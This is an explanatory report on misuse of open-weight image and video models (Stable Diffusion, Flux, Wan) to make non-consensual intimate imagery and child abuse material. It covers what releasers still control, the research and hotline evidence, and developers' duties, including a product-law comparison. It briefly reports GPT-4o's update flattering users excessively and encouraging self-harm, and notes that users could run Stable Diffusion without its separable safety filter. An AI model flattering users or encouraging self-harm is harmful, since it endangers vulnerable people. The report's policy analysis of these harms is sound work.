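# What open model developers should do after their models are misused

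## What can a developer still control after releasing a model's weights?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model that anyone can download and run. The download consists of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training that determine what it produces. DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama are open-weight models that write text. Stable Diffusion, which the London company Stability AI published with research partners in August 2022, is one that makes images from written descriptions. Most people use such models for ordinary purposes, but some use them to make sexual images of children or of real people who did not consent. A company cannot switch a model off once it has released the weights. People disagree about whether it should instead withdraw the model, disclose its training data, act against altered versions, put pressure on the sites that host them, or publish something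 safer, and each option depends on what the company still controls.

Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means sexual images of a real person, whether photographs or AI-generated, that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment from more than 100 experts, defines child sexual abuse material (CSAM) as content that depicts sexually explicit conduct involving children. CSAM can include AI-generated images. Older writing often calls NCII and CSAM "deepfake pornography" and "child pornography". Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) explain in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* that advocates dropped those terms because "pornography" suggests consent and legitimacy, and children cannot consent.

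### Weights, fine-tuning and adapters

An image model can be small enough to run on a good home computer. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* described the model as "a single file" of a few gigabytes that needed 6.9 gigabytes of memory on a graphics card. The releaser, meaning the company or laboratory that first publishes a model's weights, usually keeps the training data and training code private, which is why specialists prefer "open-weight" to "open source" for most of these models.

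Anyone who has the weights can also change them. They can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new data so that it does something different. A hospital might fine-tune a text model to draft medical notes. The original is called the base model, and anything made by altering it is a derivative. Some derivatives are purpose-built for abuse, meaning that their makers trained or advertised them for it, while others can be used for abuse but were not made for it.

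Full fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's weights and produces a file as big as the original. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed a method that needs fewer computing resources, which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them. The file that holds the correction is called an adapter, though people who trade in image models often call it "a LoRA".

Most of a model's weights sit in large rectangular grids of numbers, or matrices. Call one of them W. The adapter supplies two much thinner matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W. The altered model then uses

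W' = W + BA

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter of rank 16 has a B of 4,096 rows by 16 columns and an A of 16 rows by 4,096 columns. Each holds 65,536 numbers, so together they store about 131,000, or 0.8% of the original. A rank-16 correction can change W in only 16 independent directions, but in tests on several language models, Hu and colleagues found that low-rank adapters did as well as full fine-tuning or better. For GPT-3, whose weights took up 350 gigabytes, they got an adapter down to 35 megabytes by using rank 4 and correcting only some of the matrices. A hundred such adapters plus one copy of the base would take up about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35,000 gigabytes for a hundred fully fine-tuned models.

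An adapter doesn't work without its base model, because it contains only a correction to the base model's weights. Taking down the base therefore stops people who have no copy of it from using any adapter built on it, but only until they find a mirror, meaning a copy kept somewhere other than where the developer first published it. It has no effect on someone who has already downloaded both files, since they are on that person's own disk and need no connection to the original site. Taking down only the adapter has the same limit, and a file of a few dozen megabytes is easy to keep and share.

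Someone with both files can also do the addition once and save W' as an ordinary full-size model. Hu and colleagues recommended this because the merged model runs as fast as the original, and *BaLoRA* (2026), a variant of the method, merges in the same way. The merged model no longer needs a separate copy of the base, so it would keep working even if the base were removed everywhere.

### From releaser to user

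In evidence to the US Congress, Stability AI (2023) described a simple route to the public in which it releases a model, other developers adapt it or build on it, and users reach the result through a hosted application. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper et al., 2025) describes a longer route that includes a hosting platform, a site such as Hugging Face, GitHub or Civitai that stores and distributes models. Modifiers download the base model from the platform and upload their derivatives to it, and other modifiers then download and alter those. Some derivatives end up in applications, but some users run a model at home instead.

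The numbers swell along the way. There are few releasers of capable image and video models and few large platforms, but Hugging Face hosts more than three million models, and users of Civitai trained 446,000 adapters on that site in 2024 alone. Kamachee and colleagues therefore regard releasers and platforms as the two bottlenecks. Each actor sees a different part of what goes on:

| Actor | What it can see | What it can stop |
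|---|---|---|
| Releaser | Its training data and test results; derivatives that others post publicly; activity on its own services | Downloads from its own pages; use of its own services |
| Hosting platform | Uploaded files, their descriptions and the accounts behind them | Storage and downloads on its own site |
| Modifier | The data and purpose behind its derivative | Its own publication of that derivative |
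| Application operator | Users' requests, the photographs they upload and the images they get back | Single requests; whole accounts |
| User at home | Everything that user makes | That user's own conduct |

Developers who release a model's weights can see little of what other people do with them, but they can learn a little more at the point of download. Hugging Face lets developers require users to request access to a model, which makes the model "gated". Hugging Face's *Gated datasets* describes a similar arrangement for datasets, in which the dataset's author receives each applicant's username and email address. A list like that shows who took a copy from the official page, but not what they did with it or whom they gave it to.

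The application operator sees the most of how a model is used, but it may profit from misuse. Ding and colleagues describe a lucrative trade in "nudifier" applications, which turn an ordinary photograph of a person into a nude image within minutes. The operator of such a service could refuse those requests, but it would then have no business. When someone runs a model at home, nobody else on the chain sees anything unless the images get out.

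The web developer Buytaert (2026) points out in *Responsibility follows control* that open weights "unbundle" control that a single company would otherwise hold.

### What the releaser gives up

When a developer keeps a model's weights and serves the model only through its own website or programming interface, every request passes through its computers. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the developer can then monitor use, limit how fast anyone uses the model, investigate abuse, revoke a customer's access, update the safeguards, or discontinue the model. A developer that releases the weights loses all of these controls over downloaded copies.

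In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it served itself, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It would not be able to do the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it published that model's weights in August 2025. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares the two cases and reports that gpt-oss-120b was downloaded from Hugging Face over three million times a month. If OpenAI stopped offering the weights, people could still run the copies they already had.

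The same contrast appeared among image generators in 2022. In April, OpenAI released DALL-E 2 only through its own interface. It blocked explicit prompts and the names of celebrities, suspended suspicious accounts and kept changing the safeguards as problems came up. Researchers still got some explicit images out of it, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it at scale to make sexual images of particular people. Four months later, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion with a licence and a safety filter. The filter was on by default, but it was a separate component, so anyone who downloaded the model could run it without the filter.

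A company that keeps its model's weights may not use the control this gives it. In late December 2025, users of xAI's Grok were producing up to 7,751 sexualised images an hour. But xAI hosted Grok, so it could at least turn off image generation, which a developer cannot do for copies of weights it has released.

### What the releaser keeps

The developer still controls its own pages on hosting platforms. It can delete the model files there, require users to request access, or rewrite the model card, which describes the model and its limits. Deleting the files stops new downloads from that page. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges that removal from the big platforms is a significant barrier to many casual misusers, but that motivated ones can still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere.

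A developer's power under the licence depends on the terms it set at release. Stable Diffusion first came out under a licence from the OpenRAIL-M family. The version by BigScience (2022), a research collaboration, forbids exploiting minors and impersonating people without their consent, and it requires anyone who distributes a derivative to impose the same prohibitions. But its copyright permission is irrevocable, so the developer cannot withdraw it from people who keep to the terms. BigScience also reserved a right to restrict misuse of the model "remotely or otherwise", though it is hard to see how a developer could do this when the file is on a computer that never contacts it. The Community License of Stability AI (2024) is stricter on paper. It is revocable and explicitly covers fine-tuned models and adapters. If the company ends a user's licence for a breach, the user must delete the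 model and everything derived from it.

Many releasers never reserved such rights. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Only 21.2% came with an acceptable use policy, and 61.4% carried permissive open-source licences, which grant broad rights and leave almost no room for restrictions on use. Restrictive terms can also be lost downstream. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that restrictive clauses disappeared in 35.5% of the cases where a model went into an application.

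A developer can still control how its name is used. Both of the licences just described restrict use of the licensor's trademarks, and BigScience's also forbids any suggestion of endorsement. The developer can therefore publicly disown a derivative and object if its maker uses the connection to promote it. However, Stability AI's terms require anyone who distributes a derivative to display the words "Powered by Stability AI", so even an abusive derivative would carry the company's name if its maker complied.

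Many developers who release a model's weights also run a hosted version, as Stability AI did from the start with DreamStudio. They have all the controls of a closed developer over that version. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, suggests treating abuse of comparable hosted systems as a clue to how people misuse downloaded copies, whose use the developer cannot see. The clue is weak because people who expect a hosted service to refuse them have reason to go elsewhere.

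After releasing a model's weights, a developer can still disclose information about its training data and safeguards, as easily years later as on the first day. Most developers who release weights don't publish the training dataset, so they may be the only ones who can tell what a model learned from, and outsiders have to ask them. When Kamachee and colleagues asked the developers of ten popular open-weight video models for details of their safeguards, only one replied, and its reply was brief.

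A developer can't take down altered versions of its model that other people have posted on public platforms, but it can search for them and report the ones made for abuse. Tse and colleagues count such searches among the few indirect ways a developer can still monitor its model after release. The platform decides whether to remove a reported version, though a request from the base model's developer may carry more weight than one from a stranger.

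Finally, a developer controls its future releases, including the data it trains on, the safeguards it builds in, and how far it opens access. It cannot make anyone switch to the new model, but it can delay publishing the weights, which is irreversible. In 2026 Z.AI first let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access and offered the model through its own interface. It finished its safety evaluations before publishing the weights, and until then it could still have decided to withhold them.

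## What misuse has been found, and how would a developer learn of it?

Academics, journalists, police and child-protection hotlines have produced most of the public evidence on how people misuse open-weight image and video models. Very little has come from the companies that released them. What a developer can reasonably do about misuse depends on how much it knows, and knowing that a model could make abusive images is very different from knowing that people are trading versions of it built for that purpose. Four levels of knowledge are worth keeping apart:

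| Level | What the developer knows | Evidence that would be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Possible misuse | The model could make abusive images, perhaps after fine-tuning | A safety test, or abuse of a similar model |
| Documented case | Somebody has used this model for abuse at least once | A police investigation, or a confirmed report from a victim |
| Documented pattern | People use this model for abuse repeatedly | Counts across a platform or over time |
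| Purpose-built derivatives in circulation | People share versions of this model that someone made or advertised for abuse | The derivatives themselves, with descriptions or training data that give away their purpose |

A developer may not move through these levels in order. A hotline could find an adapter made for abuse before anyone has traced an image to the base model. Evidence about one company's model shows another company only that misuse is possible, but every developer of a capable image model now starts with at least that evidence. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* mentions an earlier report, written with the child-safety nonprofit Thorn, which found that open image models could be used to create realistic imagery of child sexual exploitation.

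### Models that imitate real people

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted publicly downloadable models that produce deepfakes, meaning synthetic images of identifiable people. They relied on metadata (names, descriptions, tags, upload dates and download counts) and did not run the models. Uploaders on Civitai could tag a model as depicting a well-known person, and by the end of 2024, 34,439 models had that tag. People had downloaded them 14.9 million times since the site opened in November 2022, an average of about 430 downloads per model. Four in five of these models were adapters. Not everyone depicted was famous, and one person whom an uploader had labelled a celebrity had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

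The same authors' finding that 96% of deepfake models target women comes from a smaller sample. They searched Civitai and Hugging Face for derivatives of Stable Diffusion and Flux, left out those with few downloads, and labelled the remaining 15,349 by hand from their names and descriptions. The 96% is a share of the about 2,080 models that depicted an identifiable person. Civitai hosted nine in ten of them.

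Flux is the more interesting case for a developer because its misuse grew so quickly. Black Forest Labs released it in August 2024. By the end of that year, 29% of the Flux derivatives in the sample depicted real people, compared with 7.3% for Stable Diffusion. People had downloaded the Flux ones from Civitai over 700,000 times, nearly as often as they had downloaded the Stable Diffusion ones in more than two years. Of the Flux adapters uploaded to Civitai in December 2024, 44.3% imitated a real person. Anyone at Black Forest Labs who browsed the site that autumn could have seen this happening.

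These numbers don't count NCII, since someone can use a model of an actress to make an ordinary portrait. Only 14.5% of the 34,439 models had a suggestive tag, and fewer than 0.5% had an openly explicit one. However, Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people, so uploaders had good reason not to advertise that a model could make them. Some did so anyway in the description. One wrote that a model of an adult performer leaned towards explicit images because its training data was explicit. None of the model cards that Hawkins and colleagues examined mentioned the depicted person's consent. Their evidence therefore shows a pattern of people copying others' likenesses without apparent consent. A smaller group of these models was built to make NCII, but the tags don't show how many.

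The count could be too high or too low. Some uploaders may have used the tag for fictional people, and others may have left it off. The count also leaves out models that people kept to themselves or shared privately. Download numbers don't measure how many images were made, since one person may download a model and never use it while another makes thousands of images with it.

Only 2,804 accounts had posted models with the tag. One account had posted 975 of them, and half of the accounts had posted just one each.

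*A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) examines demand through 4,847 "bounties" posted on Civitai from October 2023 to January 2025. Bounties were public requests that offered virtual currency to whoever made the best model or image. About 62% were for an adapter and only 30% for images. This matters because the requester can keep using an adapter and pass it on to others.

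About 48% of all requests were for mature content, which under the site's ratings included graphic violence as well as nudity. Such requests did not become the majority of weekly requests until September 2024. The average payment for these requests was $6, so money was probably not the main motive for most people who answered them.

Requests for real people were less common. Ghosh and colleagues found 323, of which 289 targeted women, and classed only 24 as explicit. The last number is probably too low. They sorted the requests with a language model that refused to process the most explicit pictures, so for requests that came with explicit pictures they could search only the titles and descriptions. They would have missed any of these requests that showed the target in a picture without naming her. One person then checked the results by hand, which spared colleagues from seeing the material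 but left nobody to catch mistakes. The researchers also could not see what requesters did with the finished models, including the 299 that looked harmless on the page.

Wagner and Cetinić (2026) gathered the largest dataset, more than 40 million images and 230,000 models from Civitai, for *Perpetuating misogyny with generative AI*. In what they call an exploratory analysis, they found a disproportionate rise in explicit content and a significant number of models meant to mimic real individuals. Three teams working with different material have now reached much the same conclusion, but nearly all of their evidence on real people comes from Civitai. The data of Hawkins and of Ghosh also end before May 2025, when the site banned all models of real people. These data are good evidence of what people did with Stable Diffusion and Flux when a large platform let them, but weaker evidence of what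 is on the site now.

### Which video models attract explicit use

A single developer may care less about the total than about whether its own model is worse than its rivals. Kamachee and colleagues tried to answer this for video. They picked the ten families of general-purpose video models that had more than 10,000 monthly downloads on Hugging Face in October 2025. For each family they then counted search results for explicit and for ordinary material in three places: six forums on the discussion site Reddit, the model listings on Civitai and a related site, and the videos posted on Civitai. From the counts they worked out

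ratio = family's share of explicit results ÷ family's share of ordinary results

Wan 2.x, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, had 40.08% of the explicit results on Reddit and 15.79% of the ordinary ones, a ratio of 2.54. A ratio of 1 would mean that the family is as prominent in explicit material as in ordinary material. Dividing by the ordinary share roughly adjusts for popularity, since a popular model will turn up more often in both.

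These are the four families with the highest average ratios:

| Model family | Reddit discussions | Model listings | Videos on Civitai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 2.54 | 1.50 | 1.04 |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 1.90 | 0.89 | no data |
| HunyuanVideo | 0.70 | 0.67 | 1.48 |
| LTX-Video | 0.04 | 2.33 | 0.17 |

Wan 2.x was the only family with a ratio above 1 in all three places. The ratio is misleading when one model has nearly the whole market, because it can't rise far above 1. Wan accounted for 90.62% of the ordinary videos and 94.08% of the explicit ones, a ratio of 1.04, and even if it had accounted for every explicit video, its ratio would have been just 1.10. The ratio can also mislead when a model's share is small. LTX-Video had only a few per cent of the model listings of either kind, and its ratio ranges from 0.04 to 2.33 depending on the place.

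Alibaba says in its technical report that it scored all of Wan's training data for explicit content and filtered it accordingly, but the report gives no details. Kamachee and colleagues infer from how people use the model that the filter was not a strong safeguard. That is plausible, but makers of explicit videos may also have chosen Wan because it was better at realistic human movement. Nobody outside Alibaba can distinguish between these explanations without knowing what the filter removed.

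The evidence also doesn't separate abuse from lawful explicit material. The ratio includes explicit material of every kind because searching for NCII itself would have raised serious legal and ethical problems. Adults can lawfully make explicit videos of people who don't exist, and these count towards the ratio just as much as a video of somebody's classmate. The results document a pattern of explicit use that gives Alibaba a strong reason to look for abuse among Wan's derivatives, but they don't show how much it would find.

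A low ratio does not rule out serious misuse later, either. For comparison, the paper reports a ratio of 0.58 on Reddit in November 2025 for Grok Imagine, xAI's hosted video generator. People began mass-producing sexualised images with Grok the following month.

### Child sexual abuse material

Academics cannot lawfully collect CSAM in most places, so the main counts come from hotlines. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation, has legal permission to view and assess such material. In 2025 its analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as showing realistic child sexual abuse, according to the IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026). They identified 3,443 AI-generated videos that year, up from 13 in 2024.

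*AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF identified 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, up from 4,512 in all of 2025. InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026) states that these figures count only still images, so they should not be compared with the total of 8,029 for images and videos.

Hotline counts depend on where analysts look and what the public reports, so they can rise even when the amount of material online does not. Still, a change in search effort could hardly explain a rise from 13 videos to 3,443. The counts are more likely to be too low than too high, because much of this material sits on private devices or moves through encrypted networks that the IWF cannot see into.

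IWF analysts have also found the models themselves. They counted 202 on one dark-web forum in December 2025, including some that offenders had trained to reproduce the likenesses of identified victims of abuse. These are purpose-built derivatives by any definition, whereas the purpose of the models of actresses on Civitai has to be guessed from tags and hints. The IWF does not say how many came from each base model, so a developer reading its report could not tell whether any were built on its own model.

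*A Core Demographic of People Who Love AI* (Tangermann, 2026), which draws on a Bloomberg feature, reports that offenders use more than 500 open models for CSAM, up from fewer than a dozen two years earlier. The count comes from Rebecca Portnoff, a child-safety specialist whom Bloomberg interviewed. She is well placed to know, but the figure deserves caution because the article gives no method and it is unclear whether the 500 are base models, derivatives or both.

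Tangermann also wrote that reports of AI-generated CSAM to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house, passed 1.5 million in 2025, up from 67,000 in 2024. Kamachee and colleagues note that the 2024 figure covers not only images but also reports about grooming guides and nudifier applications. If the category stayed the same, the 2025 figure counts reports connected with generative AI and does not show how many involved an open-weight model.

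Individual cases are easier to connect to a model. Police alleged that one man had made photorealistic sexual images of minors with Stable Diffusion and add-ons from other users, according to an NBC News account quoted by Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law. If the allegation is right, this is a documented misuse of Stability AI's model, and the add-ons suggest that people had also built derivatives for this purpose. When NBC News asked Stability AI about the case, the company replied that it had always prohibited such use.

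An investigation carried by the Rainforest Journalism Fund also confirmed that offenders had used images of at least 18 children and teenagers to make CSAM. The offenders used freely available image software and adapters, and shared the results on dark-web forums.

### Why so little of this reaches the developer

The company behind the base model did not discover the misuse in any of these cases, partly because people run the models at home and partly because offenders avoid services where a developer could watch them. IWF analysts have seen offenders warn one another not to use hosted models, for fear of being traced, and some forums ban members who try. A developer that monitors only its own website will therefore tend to see careless or curious users and miss the people who share models made from images of known victims.

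OpenAI hosts ChatGPT itself, so it can see and do much more about misuse than a developer can once its weights are downloaded. In November 2026 it released a classifier that detects possible CSAM, including AI-generated images, and offered it free to vetted organisations. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that reviewers at fal, an early user, confirmed 72% of the tool's high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM. When ChatGPT users look for abusive material, OpenAI can now interrupt them, delete the conversation and suspend the account for 24 hours. A company that releases weights could use the same classifier, but only on the version of its model that it hosts.

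Many developers don't seem to have looked very hard for possible misuse before release either. A developer could learn a good deal about it by fine-tuning its own model as an abuser might and testing the result. Kamachee and colleagues found no mention of such tests in the technical reports of any of the ten video model families.

The law makes it hard to test whether a model can produce CSAM, because a successful test would create illegal images. In July 2026 researchers announced a method that avoids this by checking a model for harmful capabilities without generating any output (WebWire, *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*). The British government has also moved to let designated bodies such as the IWF test models, which the IWF wants to do both before and after release.

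### Channels that would tell it more

The easiest way for a developer to learn more after release is to search the public platforms. Hawkins and colleagues collected their data through public interfaces on Civitai and Hugging Face. A developer could similarly count derivatives of its own model every month, broken down by type and by the account that posted them. This would reveal patterns and openly advertised derivatives within weeks, but it would miss any that uploaders had disguised. A suspicious name alone also proves little. When Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face in January 2026 for coded terms that people often associate with abuse, they found over 26,000 models, but they caution that such terms don't clearly show what a model is for.

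Platforms also hold information that outsiders cannot search for. Hawkins and colleagues report that Civitai said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for CSAM and was removing between five and ten models a month. A blocked upload never appears on the site, so the base model's developer will learn of it only if the platform tells them. If the platform shared the base model's name, the date and the reason for the refusal, even without the file or the uploader's name, the developer would know, rather than suspect, that somebody had built a derivative for misuse.

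Hotlines could do something similar for material that never reaches a mainstream platform. The IWF already works with AI developers who join as members. Since an adapter needs its base model, an analyst who finds an adapter can often work out which model family it belongs to. Some images also carry metadata that names the model and adapters used to make them, although offenders can remove it. If the IWF had broken down the 202 models on that forum by base model, each affected developer could have learned of the problem without handling anything illegal.

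Companies can also warn one another. OpenAI has joined Lantern, a programme run by the industry group Tech Coalition, through which companies share signals about child sexual exploitation across platforms. Developers of open-weight models might benefit from joining, but a signal about an account or an image will help them only if it also identifies a model.

Victims are often the first to know that a fake sexual image of them exists, and young people increasingly report such images. Report Remove, a British service through which under-18s can ask for sexual images of themselves to be taken down, received 420 reports in the first half of 2026 from children who believed that someone had faked or altered the image, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to InternetUA. But a child who finds such an image cannot tell which model made it and should not be expected to track down the developer.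 These reports will usually reach a developer only after a hotline or the police have examined the image.

Developers can also learn of misuse by reading published research. Black Forest Labs could have learned about the derivatives of Flux from Hawkins and colleagues in 2025, and Alibaba could have learned about Wan 2.x from Kamachee and colleagues that December. Alibaba could have learned even earlier, because the researchers asked the company for comment while they were working on the paper, but it did not reply.

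## Why would a developer owe anything for what others do with its model?

A developer that learns its model was misused may ask why it should do anything, since somebody else made the abusive images and probably broke the model's licence in doing so. Suppose a company publishes the weights of a general image model, and designers, teachers and small game studios start using it. A few months later, a man trains an adapter on photographs of a former colleague, makes sexual images of her and posts the adapter on a hosting platform, where strangers download it. The company does not know the man or the woman.

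A developer might owe something to a person harmed by misuse of its model because it helped cause the harm, could have foreseen it, later learned of it, can reduce it, or gained from releasing the model. These reasons support different duties, and some are weak on their own.

### Causing the harm and foreseeing it

The man's adapter does nothing without the base model, so the company contributed to the harm. Qiwei, Santo and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Position* that AI researchers should help limit the damage from abuse because academics developed many of the techniques that abusers now use. Members of one large forum for sexual deepfakes pointed each other to tools whose code pages cite 43 academic papers. Some researchers reply that stopping abusers is a job for the law. Qiwei and colleagues answer that legislation takes years while the technology changes within weeks.

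However, many people contribute to any harm. The maker of the man's graphics card, the inventors of LoRA and his electricity supplier all contributed to this one, and nobody thinks they owe his colleague anything. The man also chose to make the images after the company released the model. He is an adult who knew what he was doing, and blaming the company seems to treat him as part of the machinery. In *Responsibility follows control*, Buytaert, who founded the free website software Drupal, takes this view of it. Anyone can copy Drupal and run a fraudulent website with it, but the site's owner is responsible for the fraud.

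This is a good reason to blame the man most, but it doesn't clear everyone else. Buytaert also mentions that in many US states a bar can be liable if it serves a visibly drunk customer who goes on to hurt someone. The customer chose to drink, but the bar chose to serve them when it could see what might happen, and the customer's blame doesn't reduce the bar's. Still, the example depends on what the bar could see as well as on its supplying the drink.

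The company could add that the man would have used another model. Thorn's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials*, a case study of Stable Diffusion 1.5, similarly concedes that good practices by the original developers, such as cleaning their data, would probably have had limited effect unless the hobbyists who fine-tuned the model had followed them too. Thorn still calls those practices critical.

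The same case shows how hard it can be to say who "the developer" is. Runway released version 1.5, which built on earlier work with a research group in Munich. Stability AI supplied the computing power and, with Hugging Face, paid for work on the training dataset. All of them would have a duty if any contribution were enough, and none would if only a sole cause counted. Having contributed gives a company a reason to look into the matter that an uninvolved company doesn't have, but it doesn't determine what the company should do.

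Foreseeability narrows down who might be responsible, since a developer of image models has reason to expect this abuse and an electricity supplier has no particular reason to. Kamachee and colleagues conclude that a developer foreseeably contributes to avoidable harm if it trains a realistic video model without effectively filtering out explicit material, doesn't add sufficient safeguards after training and then publishes the weights. The company might have pleaded surprise in 2022, but it can't in late 2026 because the evidence about Stable Diffusion and Flux is public. It only needs to have foreseen that some people would do this kind of thing, not who would do it or to whom.

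But foreseeing misuse can't be enough to make a release wrong, because then selling cameras would be wrong too. A company that publishes an image model can be sure it will have good uses too. Artists can adapt it to their own style, researchers can examine it, and a small business can run it without depending on a larger one. Buytaert would let governments block a release only if the model made mass-casualty or comparable harm much easier and blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. Under that rule, governments couldn't block the image model, because ordinary abuse isn't harm on that scale.

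How much the good uses count depends on what someone is asking the company to do. Ding and Suresh (2025), in *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem*, distinguish general models that some people misuse from programs built only to make NCII. They cite one program that could not produce the same results from pictures of men because its developers had trained it specifically on images of women. Nobody loses a legitimate tool if a program like that disappears. The designers and teachers would lose something if the company withdrew its general model, so their interests weigh heavily against withdrawal. But they would lose nothing if the company reported the man's adapter to the platform.

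Foreseeability is also mostly about what the company should have done before release. A company that filtered its data and tested the model carefully could fairly say it had met that duty. It might still owe something later if it learns more.

### Learning of the harm and being able to reduce it

Suppose the woman's lawyer writes to the company with a link to the adapter. Before the letter, the man was one of perhaps a million users the company couldn't see. Now the company is closer to the bar's position. It can't take back the man's copy, but strangers who download the adapter also need the base model, which the company still offers on its own page. If it ignores the letter, it is choosing not to act on a harm it knows about.

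If a developer's duty begins only when it knows about misuse, a company can avoid the duty by not looking. The usual remedy is to extend the duty to misuse the company should have known about. That seems fair for a business that could count derivatives of its model every month. It would be harsh on a student who published a model two years ago and has since moved on, although the student could still be expected to read a letter reporting misuse.

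The company's power to help is a separate reason to act, whether or not it is at fault. Someone who smells gas outside a neighbour's house should call the gas company even if they had nothing to do with the leak. Buytaert makes a related point, arguing that control shows who could still have changed the outcome. By this reasoning, the platform owes the woman more than the company does, since it can delete the adapter and the company can only ask. The company might only need to alert the platform promptly, with enough detail to act on.

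A company's power to act against misuse is a reason to act only if acting would do some good, which deleting a model would not if abusers simply went elsewhere. Qiwei and colleagues accept that no technical defence will be perfect, but expect even modest obstacles to deter teenagers and former partners, who often lack the skill to get round them. Evidence about how people behave could prove this expectation wrong.

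Hobbyists are a harder case. Thorn notes that individuals and informal groups, rather than corporations, make most of the Stable Diffusion 1.5 derivatives that offenders use. These developers may lack tools for detecting CSAM in training data, and they have less reputation to lose than a company. Some doubt that synthetic material does harm. If responsible release required lawyers and a moderation team, honest hobbyists would stop publishing models and only companies would be left.

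What developers owe can depend on their resources, however. The student can forward a report or take down a page in a few minutes, while a company with paying customers can hire someone to search for abuse. Thorn also suggests that large institutions publish cleaned and independently audited datasets, which would help hobbyists, who can't do that work themselves. A lack of money doesn't excuse the man who trained an adapter on his colleague, because he could have avoided the harm by not training it.

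Critics of takedowns also worry that a developer who could have any derivative of its model removed might target a competitor's version, or one that drops a restriction the developer imposed for political reasons. People build on open weights partly to escape that kind of control. Buytaert also warns that rules only the largest laboratories can meet would protect them from competition without necessarily making anyone safer.

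One answer is for the developer to report and the platform to decide, using published rules and giving the uploader a chance to appeal. This helps, but a platform that wants to keep a popular developer happy may do whatever the developer asks. Developers can reduce this risk by asking for removal only when there is evidence that someone made or advertised the derivative for abuse. The objection has much less force against other duties, such as answering victims' letters or publishing what the developer knows about its training data, because these give the developer no power over anyone.

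### Benefiting from the release

A company can make money from a model it gives away, for example by selling a hosted version, and the attention may help it hire people and raise funds. The woman got nothing from the release, so it seems unfair for the company to keep the gains and leave her to deal with all of the consequences.

The company's decision to release the model led to both the gains and the harm, so if it claims credit for the designers' work, it must also accept some responsibility for the man's. This holds even if, as the company might reply, it earns its money from designers and makes nothing from the man, and the public has gained more from the free model than the company has.

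Benefit is a poor guide to what the company should do, because the company could meet an obligation based on benefit by paying for victims' support just as well as by searching for adapters. Benefit is more useful for deciding how much effort to expect. We can expect a good deal from a company that built a business on the model, but little from the student who gave one away. Benefit also helps explain why goodwill may not be enough. Thorn observes that companies that create or host models have a financial incentive to keep doing so, while precautions cost money.

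### Warnings and recalls in product law

Courts have long decided what manufacturers owe after selling a product. Many U.S. courts look to the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of the law published in 1998 by the American Law Institute, a private body of legal experts. It covers commercial sellers, so it would fit a company better than a hobbyist who gives weights away. It is a useful comparison whether or not a court would treat a model's weights as a product.

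Under Section 10, a seller is liable for harm that results from its failure to warn after a sale if a reasonable person in its position would have given a warning. The section sets four conditions for when a reasonable person would do so, and the injured person has to prove all of them. The duty can arise even if the product was not defective when the seller sold it.

The US District Court for the District of New Hampshire considered these conditions in *Jenks v. NH Motor Speedway* (2012). Roderick Jenks was seriously injured in 2006 when he fell from the back of a golf car at a racetrack. The car's only warning about riding there was on the dashboard. Three years earlier, a lawyer for the family of someone who had died in a similar fall had asked the manufacturer, Textron, to put a warning on the back. One of Textron's lawyers asked for more details but apparently told nobody else in the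 company. The court let the claim about a continuing duty to warn proceed, without deciding whether Textron was liable.

| Condition in section 10 | Textron's golf car | The company's image model |
|---|---|---|
| The seller knows, or reasonably should know, that the product poses a substantial risk | Accident data and the family's letter | Research on similar models; the letter from the woman's lawyer |
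| The seller can identify people to warn, and can assume they are unaware of the risk | Textron knew which dealer owned the car | It can identify platforms and some application developers, but few of the people who downloaded the model; the man already knows |
| A warning can reach these people, and they can act on it | Textron could supply a sticker for the back of the car | A platform can delete the adapter; the man will ignore a warning |
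| The risk is great enough to justify the burden | Serious injury or death, against the cost of stickers | Severe harm, against the cost of a few messages; reaching every user may be impossible |

The man's misuse of the model wouldn't by itself defeat the comparison. Textron didn't intend people to ride on the back of its golf car either, but the court noted that under New Hampshire law a manufacturer's duty to warn extends to all reasonably foreseeable uses.

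The comparison is weaker when it comes to who receives the warning. A sticker protects the person who reads it, but the man who reads a warning about NCII is in no danger, and his colleague, who never used the model, can do nothing with one. Labeling the finished image as AI-generated would not help her much either. Qiwei and colleagues point out that such labels protect viewers from deception, whereas the person depicted is harmed because somebody used her likeness without consent. So section 10 gives the company good reason to warn platforms and application developers, who may not know about the adapter and can do something about it, but little reason to add another warning to the model card.

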